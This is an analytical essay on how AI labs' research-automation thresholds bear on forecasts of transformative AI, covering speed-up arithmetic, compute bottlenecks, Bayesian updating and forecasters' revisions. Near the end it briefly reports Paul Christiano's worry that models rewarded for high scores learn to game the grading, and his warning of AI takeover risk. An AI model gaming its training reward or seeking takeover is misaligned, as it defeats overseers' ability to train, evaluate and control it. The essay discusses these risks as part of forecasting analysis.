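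The formula assumes that tasks are done one after another, but in a real project many run side by side, and the finishing date depends on the slowest chain of tasks that must be done in order. Researchers with cheap agents would also change what they do, for example by running many more routine experiments, and the formula leaves out the benefit of that. But someone has to check the AI's work, and if checking adds five days to the 28-day project, the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 3.

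A 3.6-fold speed-up in research would raise overall AI progress by less, because computing power would still grow at its old pace. If better algorithms and more computing power contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's example, overall progress would be (3.6 + 1) / 2 = 2.3 times as fast. If algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of research effort, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. A company that had automated 80 percent of its research could therefore fall above or below Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling of the rate of progress.

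### From a speed-up to calendar time

Suppose transformative AI is six years away at the baseline pace of progress. It would arrive in three years if progress were sustained at twice that pace, and in 1.2 years at five times that pace. The first doubling removes three years, while going from two to five times the baseline pace removes only another 1.8.

When transformative AI arrives depends heavily on how long the speed-up lasts. Six months at five times the normal pace yields 2.5 years of progress. If the pace then returned to normal, the remaining 3.5 years of progress would take 3.5 years, and transformative AI would arrive after four years instead of 1.2. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires the fivefold pace to continue for several months. That is long enough to show that the speed-up isn't a fluke, but not that it will last until transformative AI arrives.

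The speedup factor and the six-year estimate also need the same baseline. An estimate made by extending today's trend already includes AI's current contribution. If AI currently multiplies progress by 1.6, reaching a factor of 2 would speed up today's pace by 2 / 1.6 = 1.25, shortening the wait from six years to 4.8. Dividing six years by 2 would count the current contribution twice. This mistake is easy to make with Anthropic's threshold because one of its baselines is the pace expected without AI.

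### When the feedback accelerates or fades

These conversions treat the speed-up as constant, but it could grow if better models do better research. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson modelled this possibility for the point at which AI has fully automated AI research, assuming a fixed supply of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which then improve the software further. But each improvement takes more effort to find than the last.

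Whether AI progress accelerates or fades depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, defined as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, doubling cumulative effort more than doubles the automated workforce, so the next doubling takes less time and growth accelerates. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and growth fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

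Chan and colleagues write the model as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is software quality, E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and it rises over time if λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* = λ/β being greater than 1.

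Estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality makes growth 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The tenfold pace comes only at the end of those 17 months. Nine doublings at the starting pace would have taken about 40 months, so the feedback saves roughly two years. If β instead exceeds λ by 0.39, each doubling takes 31 percent longer than the last, and nine doublings take more than 12 years.

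The 17-month figure also depends on the estimated λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That is odd, because researchers often duplicate one another's work, and other versions of the model don't allow λ to exceed 1. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* unchanged, but growth would then take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. Two people who agree that *r* is about 1.4 can therefore disagree by more than a year about how long the acceleration takes.

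A large jump can still come before growth fades. In a follow-up model by Davidson and Houlden, the result also depends on the initial speed-up when a company first deploys automated researchers, and on how far software is from its ultimate limits. The initial workforce could be huge. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. If a day's research takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million automated researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that OpenAI uses all its chips for research, leaving none for customers, and that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than current models. Twenty million automated researchers would also get in one another's way far more than a few thousand human researchers do.

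### Ideas get harder to find

The best historical case against a lasting acceleration is that research in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has needed ever more people to keep up the same pace. AI research has also used up some easy gains that a company can make only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

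Supporters of the feedback argument reply that *r* already accounts for this, because it measures what research yields after ideas have become harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals include values below 1, and one extends down to 0.38. The data come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some gains credited to research may have depended on larger machines, which would make the estimates too high. The estimates also omit most improvements made after the main training run, which could make them too low. Tadepalli cites an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess.

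Tadepalli adds that growth keeps accelerating only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it gets out of each chip on those tasks. If capability improves too slowly, the tasks left to people slow research down, and if efficiency improves too slowly, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The basic model doesn't separate the two and treats enough weak researchers as equal to one outstanding researcher. This is implausible, because no number of first-year students could replace the inventor of a new kind of model.

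He estimates capability from METR's time horizons. If research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that people still do. If people did 20 percent of the research, one doubling would cut their share to 8 percent and raise the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 12.5 times. Real research probably includes more work that people cannot time or score than METR's tasks do, so people's share may shrink more slowly.

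The return is 3.45 for capability, well above the 1 his test requires, but only 1.07 for efficiency. The cost of running a given ability has recently fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff have grown by a factor of about 2.4. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns met the requirement in 49 percent of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose and his model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

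AI research thresholds mostly concern capability, so they give little information about cost, which is the condition closer to failing. Anthropic's replacement criterion helps somewhat by limiting the cost to about five times that of its staff. But a forecaster also needs to know how fast the cost is falling, and no determination includes that.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) considers whether the feedback between AI capabilities and research productivity is already strong enough to sustain itself. On the paper's rough calibration, it would be if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, as employees estimated, their productivity rose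 by 9 percent per point. If AI only doubled their productivity, the gain was about 4 percent per point.

However, the average may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the figure for those points would be 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The authors think the return has been increasing. In a July note on the work, METR (2026) researchers listed many reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

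### Experiments need computing power

Automated researchers can propose many ideas quickly, but testing those ideas takes computing power. Better planning can make up for fewer experiments if labour and computing power can substitute for each other, but if each researcher needs a certain amount of computing power, most of the automated researchers will be idle.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. The estimate, called an elasticity of substitution, is based on how far each company shifted from staff to chips as chips became cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 means the two inputs can largely replace each other, while at 0 extra researchers are useless without extra computing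 power.

Their first model counts raw computing power and gives 2.58, so automation could sustain an explosion if the returns to research were high enough. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models, and gives −0.10, which is indistinguishable from 0. In that case, software progress would keep accelerating only if ideas were getting easier to find so quickly that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

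More efficient algorithms do not solve the problem in the second model. They make the chips used for experiments and the chips used for the leading model more productive by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

The data cannot settle which model is right. The analysis has only 27 observations, and it assumes that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had been constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

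The main reply is that small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. If a company can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many. That could cause a large burst of progress. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, a one-time improvement does not change whether growth keeps accelerating. For that, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

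AI could also help supply more chips. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, estimates a chance of about 50 percent that software feedback alone could sustain accelerating progress. It gives about 65 percent for feedback through better chip designs and about 80 percent for feedback through making more chips. These estimates are judgements, and both hardware routes are much slower because they depend on factories and power stations. Local opposition can also obstruct construction. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

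Training time also limits how fast AI can improve, because a leading training run can take three months or more. In the 17-month scenario, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, so most of the later gains would have to come from improving existing models after training or from much shorter training runs.

This objection weakens the evidence from some threshold crossings more than others. A shortage of chips might still slow research by a model that can replace a whole research staff. A measured doubling in the pace of progress already includes any delay that such a shortage has caused, so a forecaster does not need to discount it for that reason, but does need to ask whether the faster pace will continue.

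### Whether research ability carries over to other work

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce the rest of the economy's output. The feedback needs only narrow capabilities. Even if it accelerates, models could keep getting better at mathematics, coding and optimising training programs while progress in teaching, management or medicine continues at its old pace.

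Even within AI research, only some of the work might speed up. If a kernel already reaches half of a chip's maximum performance, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. The paper predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, which could cause growth spurts that end when the parts AI can improve approach their limits.

The strongest reply is a quotation that opens *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a talk by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025). It says robotics may take longer but predicts "automated AI engineers themselves solving all the remaining bottlenecks to fully automating everything". AI researchers have, after all, invented general learning methods before, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system could find a method for learning from far fewer examples, which would quickly improve broad abilities too.

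I find this reply plausible for work that people do on computers, but less plausible for other work. An automated AI researcher can change a training program and see within hours whether the change helped. Improving a model's biology skills may require waiting for cells to grow. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that advances in such fields may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback. GPT-6.2 Astra's nearly flat biology scores also give little sign that progress transfers automatically, though a system able to invent new learning methods might behave quite differently.

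### Broad automation and slow adoption

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes the idea that research is the main route to an economic transformation. It contrasts its view with those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who both emphasise what AI could do for science. On Epoch AI's account, research and development has produced only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity, so automating it would be worth less than automating the many other jobs. Researchers also need to act independently, interpret images and keep track of long projects, and an AI that could do all of that could do most other jobs as well.

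This objection weakens the causal argument but strengthens the argument from breadth. If replacing researchers requires abilities that most jobs need, a model that replaced Anthropic's whole research staff would be excellent evidence that transformative AI was close, even if its research contributed little to getting there. The objection also concerns the source of AI's value, not its timing. Even if office work eventually accounts for nearly all of AI's economic value, faster AI research could still bring forward the model that does that work.

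Epoch AI may also be wrong that AI research and other jobs will be automated at about the same time. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, partly because AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. If they are right, faster AI research would have more time to speed up AI progress before broad automation, but crossing an autonomy threshold in AI research would be weaker evidence about when other jobs will be automated.

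Adoption is the last step, and faster research does least to shorten it. If the six years of remaining AI progress are followed by five years in which firms reorganise, regulators approve products and builders put up factories, the total wait is 11 years. A fivefold speed-up cuts the six years to 1.2 but doesn't shorten adoption, so the total wait falls to 6.2 years, a drop of 44 percent instead of 80.

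There is little sign so far that adoption will soon become fast. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, which is less than half a percentage point a year and far below what Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition of transformative AI requires. But the executives may be judging tools much weaker than the ones faster AI research would produce.

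A small amount of adoption might start a larger process, because higher output can pay for more research and more chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation became infinite within six years. No real economy could do that, but the result suggests that the two kinds of feedback strengthen each other a great deal. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, which no company had reported by December 2026.

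### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Transformative AI could arrive without any model crossing an AI research threshold. If six years of progress remain and the pace never changes, it will arrive in six years without anyone meeting a criterion for faster progress. It also doesn't strictly require automated researchers, since only one of the three routes in Karnofsky's definition involves them. In practice, I expect a model to cross some AI research threshold first, because AI companies are trying hard to automate their own work and the lower thresholds are not demanding.

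Crossing a threshold is not sufficient for transformative AI either, and how much remains uncertain depends on the threshold. Reaching OpenAI's High level would leave nearly every step of the argument unsettled, because giving each researcher an assistant may speed up progress by only about a fifth. Replacing a whole research staff would show that AI can do the work, but there might still be too few chips to test its ideas, and progress might not keep accelerating. If progress had been five times as fast for months, it would have overcome those obstacles for the time being. The main remaining doubts would be how long that pace could continue, whether the gains extended beyond research, and how quickly people adopted the results.

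Forecasters have also judged that AI's research ability alone would probably not be enough to speed up progress greatly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasting experts how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold, with as much progress in two years as there was in the six from 2018 to 2024. They put the chance at only 18 percent, even assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. They answered before the 2026 models appeared and might well give a higher figure now.

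## How far a crossing should move a forecast

A model might cross an AI research threshold shortly before transformative AI arrives, or decades before. How far a crossing should move a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the crossing if transformative AI is close divided by its probability if transformative AI is far off. If the ratio is 1, the forecast should not move, however impressive the model is.

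### A worked example

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 ("early") and a 70 percent chance that it arrives later or never ("late"). The forecaster thinks the probability that some model would have crossed a certain AI research threshold by now is 0.8 if arrival is early and 0.3 if it is late.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

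new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 30 percent chance means odds of 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. A crossing has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3 = 2.67, which raises the odds to 1.14, or a 53 percent chance. If no model has crossed, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29, and the forecast falls to 11 percent.

If models can reach a biological threshold mostly through knowledge, a forecaster might expect some model to have crossed it by now, almost regardless of when transformative AI arrives.

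| Threshold | Chance of a crossing by now if early | Chance if late | Forecast after a crossing | Forecast after no crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 0.8 | 0.3 | 53% | 11% |
| Biological | 0.95 | 0.85 | 32% | 12.5% |

The biological crossing adds only two points because the forecaster expected it. Had it not happened, the forecaster would have been very surprised and would have cut the forecast by more than half. The two thresholds therefore differ greatly in how much a crossing should move the forecast, but a non-crossing should have nearly the same effect for either one. If no model could yet help a novice with a known weapon, that would be good evidence that AI was progressing slowly.

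The forecasts after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result, must average to the current forecast. The forecaster gives the AI research crossing a 45 percent chance, and 0.45 × 53 percent plus 0.55 × 11 percent is about 30 percent, the current forecast. Anyone who would shorten their timeline after a crossing but leave it unchanged otherwise is being inconsistent.

The probabilities also depend on the date. A threshold is most useful while its crossing is still in doubt. In 2023 a forecaster could reasonably have doubted that a model would reach a novice biological threshold within three years, so a crossing would have moved a forecast more then than it would now.

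### Reading a run of non-crossings

OpenAI rated four successive releases below High in AI Self-Improvement, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, before it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High. The four results below High are nearly the same observation, because a model released a few months after one that fell short will probably fall short as well, whether transformative AI is near or far. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 0.29 for each of the four would make a serious mistake, cutting the forecast from 30 percent to about 0.3 percent.

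The date of the first crossing is better treated as a single observation. Suppose that if arrival is early, the first crossing comes before 2026 with probability 0.3, during 2026 with probability 0.5, and later with probability 0.2. If arrival is late, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With no crossing by the end of 2025, the forecast probability of early arrival would fall from 30 to 25 percent. A crossing in 2026 would then raise it to 52 percent, just below the 53 percent in the simpler calculation, so the earlier non-crossings matter little once a crossing has happened.

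These probabilities probably overstate how much crossing OpenAI's High level should move a forecast, because that level requires a model to help only as much as a mid-career engineering assistant would. Many people who expect transformative AI to take decades would have expected a model that useful by late 2026. If the chance of a crossing by now was 0.9 with early arrival and 0.6 with late arrival, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecast rises from 30 to 39 percent, a gain of nine points instead of 23.

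The thresholds that nobody has declared crossed are weaker evidence, because few people expected them to be crossed so soon. For example, a forecaster might put the probability of early arrival at 52 percent and think that, once a model has reached High, the chance of one reaching OpenAI's Critical level by December 2026 is 0.1 if arrival is early and 0.01 if it is late. The absence of a Critical crossing lowers this forecast only to 49 percent, whereas a crossing would have raised it to 91 percent.

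The fact that no model has crossed the Critical threshold is stronger evidence against transformative AI arriving soon than against it arriving later. A forecaster who assumed it would arrive by 2028 might have given a 40 percent chance that a model would have crossed the threshold by now. Starting from the same 52 percent, the lack of a crossing would then lower the forecast to 39 percent.

### Unreliable determinations

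So far the example has assumed that outsiders know whether a model has crossed. In fact they know only what the developer has declared. Suppose the developer is right four times in five, whether or not the model has crossed. The chance of a declared crossing is then

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if arrival is early, and

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 if arrival is late.

The ratio falls from 2.67 to 1.79. A declared crossing now raises the forecast to 43 percent, and the lack of one lowers it to 18 percent.

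A developer's errors may also lean in one direction, and then they damage only one half of the evidence.

| How the developer decides | Forecast after a declared crossing | Forecast after none |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 53% | 11% |
| Wrong one time in five, in either direction | 43% | 18% |
| Reluctantly: misses half of real crossings, never declares a false one | 53% | 23% |
| Readily: declares every real crossing, and also declares one in 30 percent of cases where the model has not crossed | 42% | 11% |

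A company that wants to avoid costly safeguards will tend to be reluctant to declare a crossing. When it does declare one, outsiders can take the announcement at face value, but they should give less weight to its silence. A company that wants to advertise a powerful product will tend to declare too readily, as will one that makes precautionary designations, even if its motives are excellent. An announcement from either of these companies is only weak evidence of a crossing, but their silence is a useful sign that none has occurred.

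The companies' announcements about biology were weak evidence, both because they were expected and because the companies were quick to designate models, treating doubt as sufficient reason. On AI research, Anthropic chose not to designate a model when it had doubts. Its August statement that AI had not doubled the pace of progress therefore deserves less weight as evidence that the threshold had not been crossed.

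Self-assessment makes these leanings hard to correct. OpenAI seldom brings in outside evaluators for AI Self-Improvement, so the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that an independent body make the decision. It also proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's 50 percent time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts.

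An outside judge and a fixed number would make a crossing much easier to interpret. But two months is about 350 working hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the test suite it has used. The essay also cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly pretraining algorithms become more efficient, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. With that much uncertainty, an honest evaluator could easily misjudge whether progress had doubled.

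Revising a threshold can eliminate its value as evidence. If a company replaced its threshold whenever a model came close, it would never report a crossing, whether transformative AI was near or far, so the likelihood ratio for "not crossed" would be 1. Anthropic had other reasons for dropping AI R&D-4, but the effect on the record was similar.

Unreleased models make little difference to the forecast for a threshold like High. If an internal OpenAI model had secretly reached High in 2025, the ratio under the dated probabilities above would be 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 instead of 2.5, and the forecast should have been 56 percent instead of 52. Secrecy matters much more for thresholds such as Critical, where a few months of hidden progress at five times the normal pace could make up most of the warning time.

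### Evidence that forecasters already had

A likelihood ratio must account for what the forecaster already knows. Suppose METR's November report on Anthropic had already moved a forecaster from 30 to 50 percent. They would then expect OpenAI to reach High soon whether arrival is early (probability 0.95) or late (0.85), so the High rating would move their forecast from 50 to 53 percent. Applying the original ratio of 2.67 would give 73 percent, and most of the increase would come from counting the same progress twice.

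*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said, in the registration document it filed before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A formal declaration soon afterwards should barely change the forecast of anyone who has read that statement. Several quarters without one would be more informative. The filing is hard to weigh as evidence because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors but also benefits if they think its technology is improving fast.

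Five days after the High rating, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

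A forecaster who gives this series full weight should give less to the High rating, since a better base model probably explains both. But the series misses much of the progress in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of further training by reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Mowshowitz also attributes to Toby Ord the worry that part of the recent sharp drop in loss may be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

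A determination at least concerns the finished model, so it can add information about abilities that come from later stages of training, which the loss does not capture. The strongest reason to consider determinations is that a developer sees internal evidence that nobody else does. That advantage shrinks when outsiders such as METR see the same data.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

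The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed record of how a group of forecasters has changed its mind. It uses three milestones that resemble replacement thresholds:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
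- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last of these comes closest to transformative AI, though it leaves out physical work and the time that adoption takes.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI research accelerates rapidly during 2027. They later clarified that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and their median forecasts were somewhat later. They lengthened their timelines at the turn of the year, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

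The forecasts then shortened again. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable part of AI progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

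In August the group switched from extrapolating METR's time horizons to extrapolating coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). It switched because nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group's simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That points to the spring of 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from staff surveys at Anthropic, the date would be late 2027.

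The largest revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

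| Method used in November | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research taste, or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed per point of model capability | July or December 2027 |
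| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The group's biggest reason was METR's report. They inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, slightly more than the 1.6 that follows from METR's unrounded figures. Their August forecasts had given less than a 4 percent chance of a factor that high by November.

Such a surprising observation should move a forecast a long way if it is sound. It is also especially worth checking, because either the forecast or the measurement may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of only 1.3 times the old one. If AI accounted for 80 percent of that increase, it alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.2, and the August forecasts would have needed much less correction.

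Their last method applies likelihood reasoning by simulating futures, discarding those that do not fit the evidence, and looking at when the rest produce a Superhuman AI Researcher. Adding the observation that AI's factor was only about 1.2 in May made the predicted date later. Four of the five methods in the table point to 2027, but they share data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

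None of the listed methods uses a developer's determination as an input. The update also came out a week before OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, so the rating cannot have influenced it.

### What other forecasters cited

Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report had moved many people towards shorter timelines. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He cites METR's findings and rapid progress in fields where a computer can check the answer. His essay also appeared before the High rating.

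Cotra comes closest to using a threshold, since she judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own, though Anthropic had not declared a crossing. But her forecast rests on METR's measurements, with the threshold serving as a yardstick. She also warned that simply extending a compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. In late November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). The word "minimal" suggests a lower bar than Hassabis's,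 so the two forecasts may be closer than they seem.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, spoke about danger instead of dates for AGI. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes his view that there is a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His concern was that rewarding models for high scores in training teaches them to game the grading. His forecast implies very capable AI soon, but it is a claim about control as much as timing. None of the three is reported to have given a threshold crossing as a reason.

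A supposed warning from OpenAI also spread in November. *Машина, которая сама себя улучшает. В OpenAI предупреждают о сценарии техноапокалипсиса* (Antipov, 2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, reported that the company feared a turning point as early as 2027. The report was based on *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist had published the day before. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), the essay said people "could conceivably see a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. Pachocki was comparing this with the recent burst of AI results in mathematics, and Lorica adds that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to the discoveries.

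"Could conceivably" is much weaker than the headline, and the sentence is about better ways of training models, not an economic transformation. The anxiety was real, though. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki had called in September for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

In his essay, Pachocki relies on perplexity, not on OpenAI's High rating from the same week. He associates groundbreaking mathematics with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 and expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the pace since February, but almost three years at the earlier pace. The expected date therefore depends heavily on whether a trend less than a year old continues.

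Published forecasts have a mixed record, and recently most have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that events company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast were off by the same proportion, his two to three years would become two to nine. Nobody has shown that an error measured over months carries over to years, but the wider range is a reason not to treat a developer's date as much firmer than its determinations.
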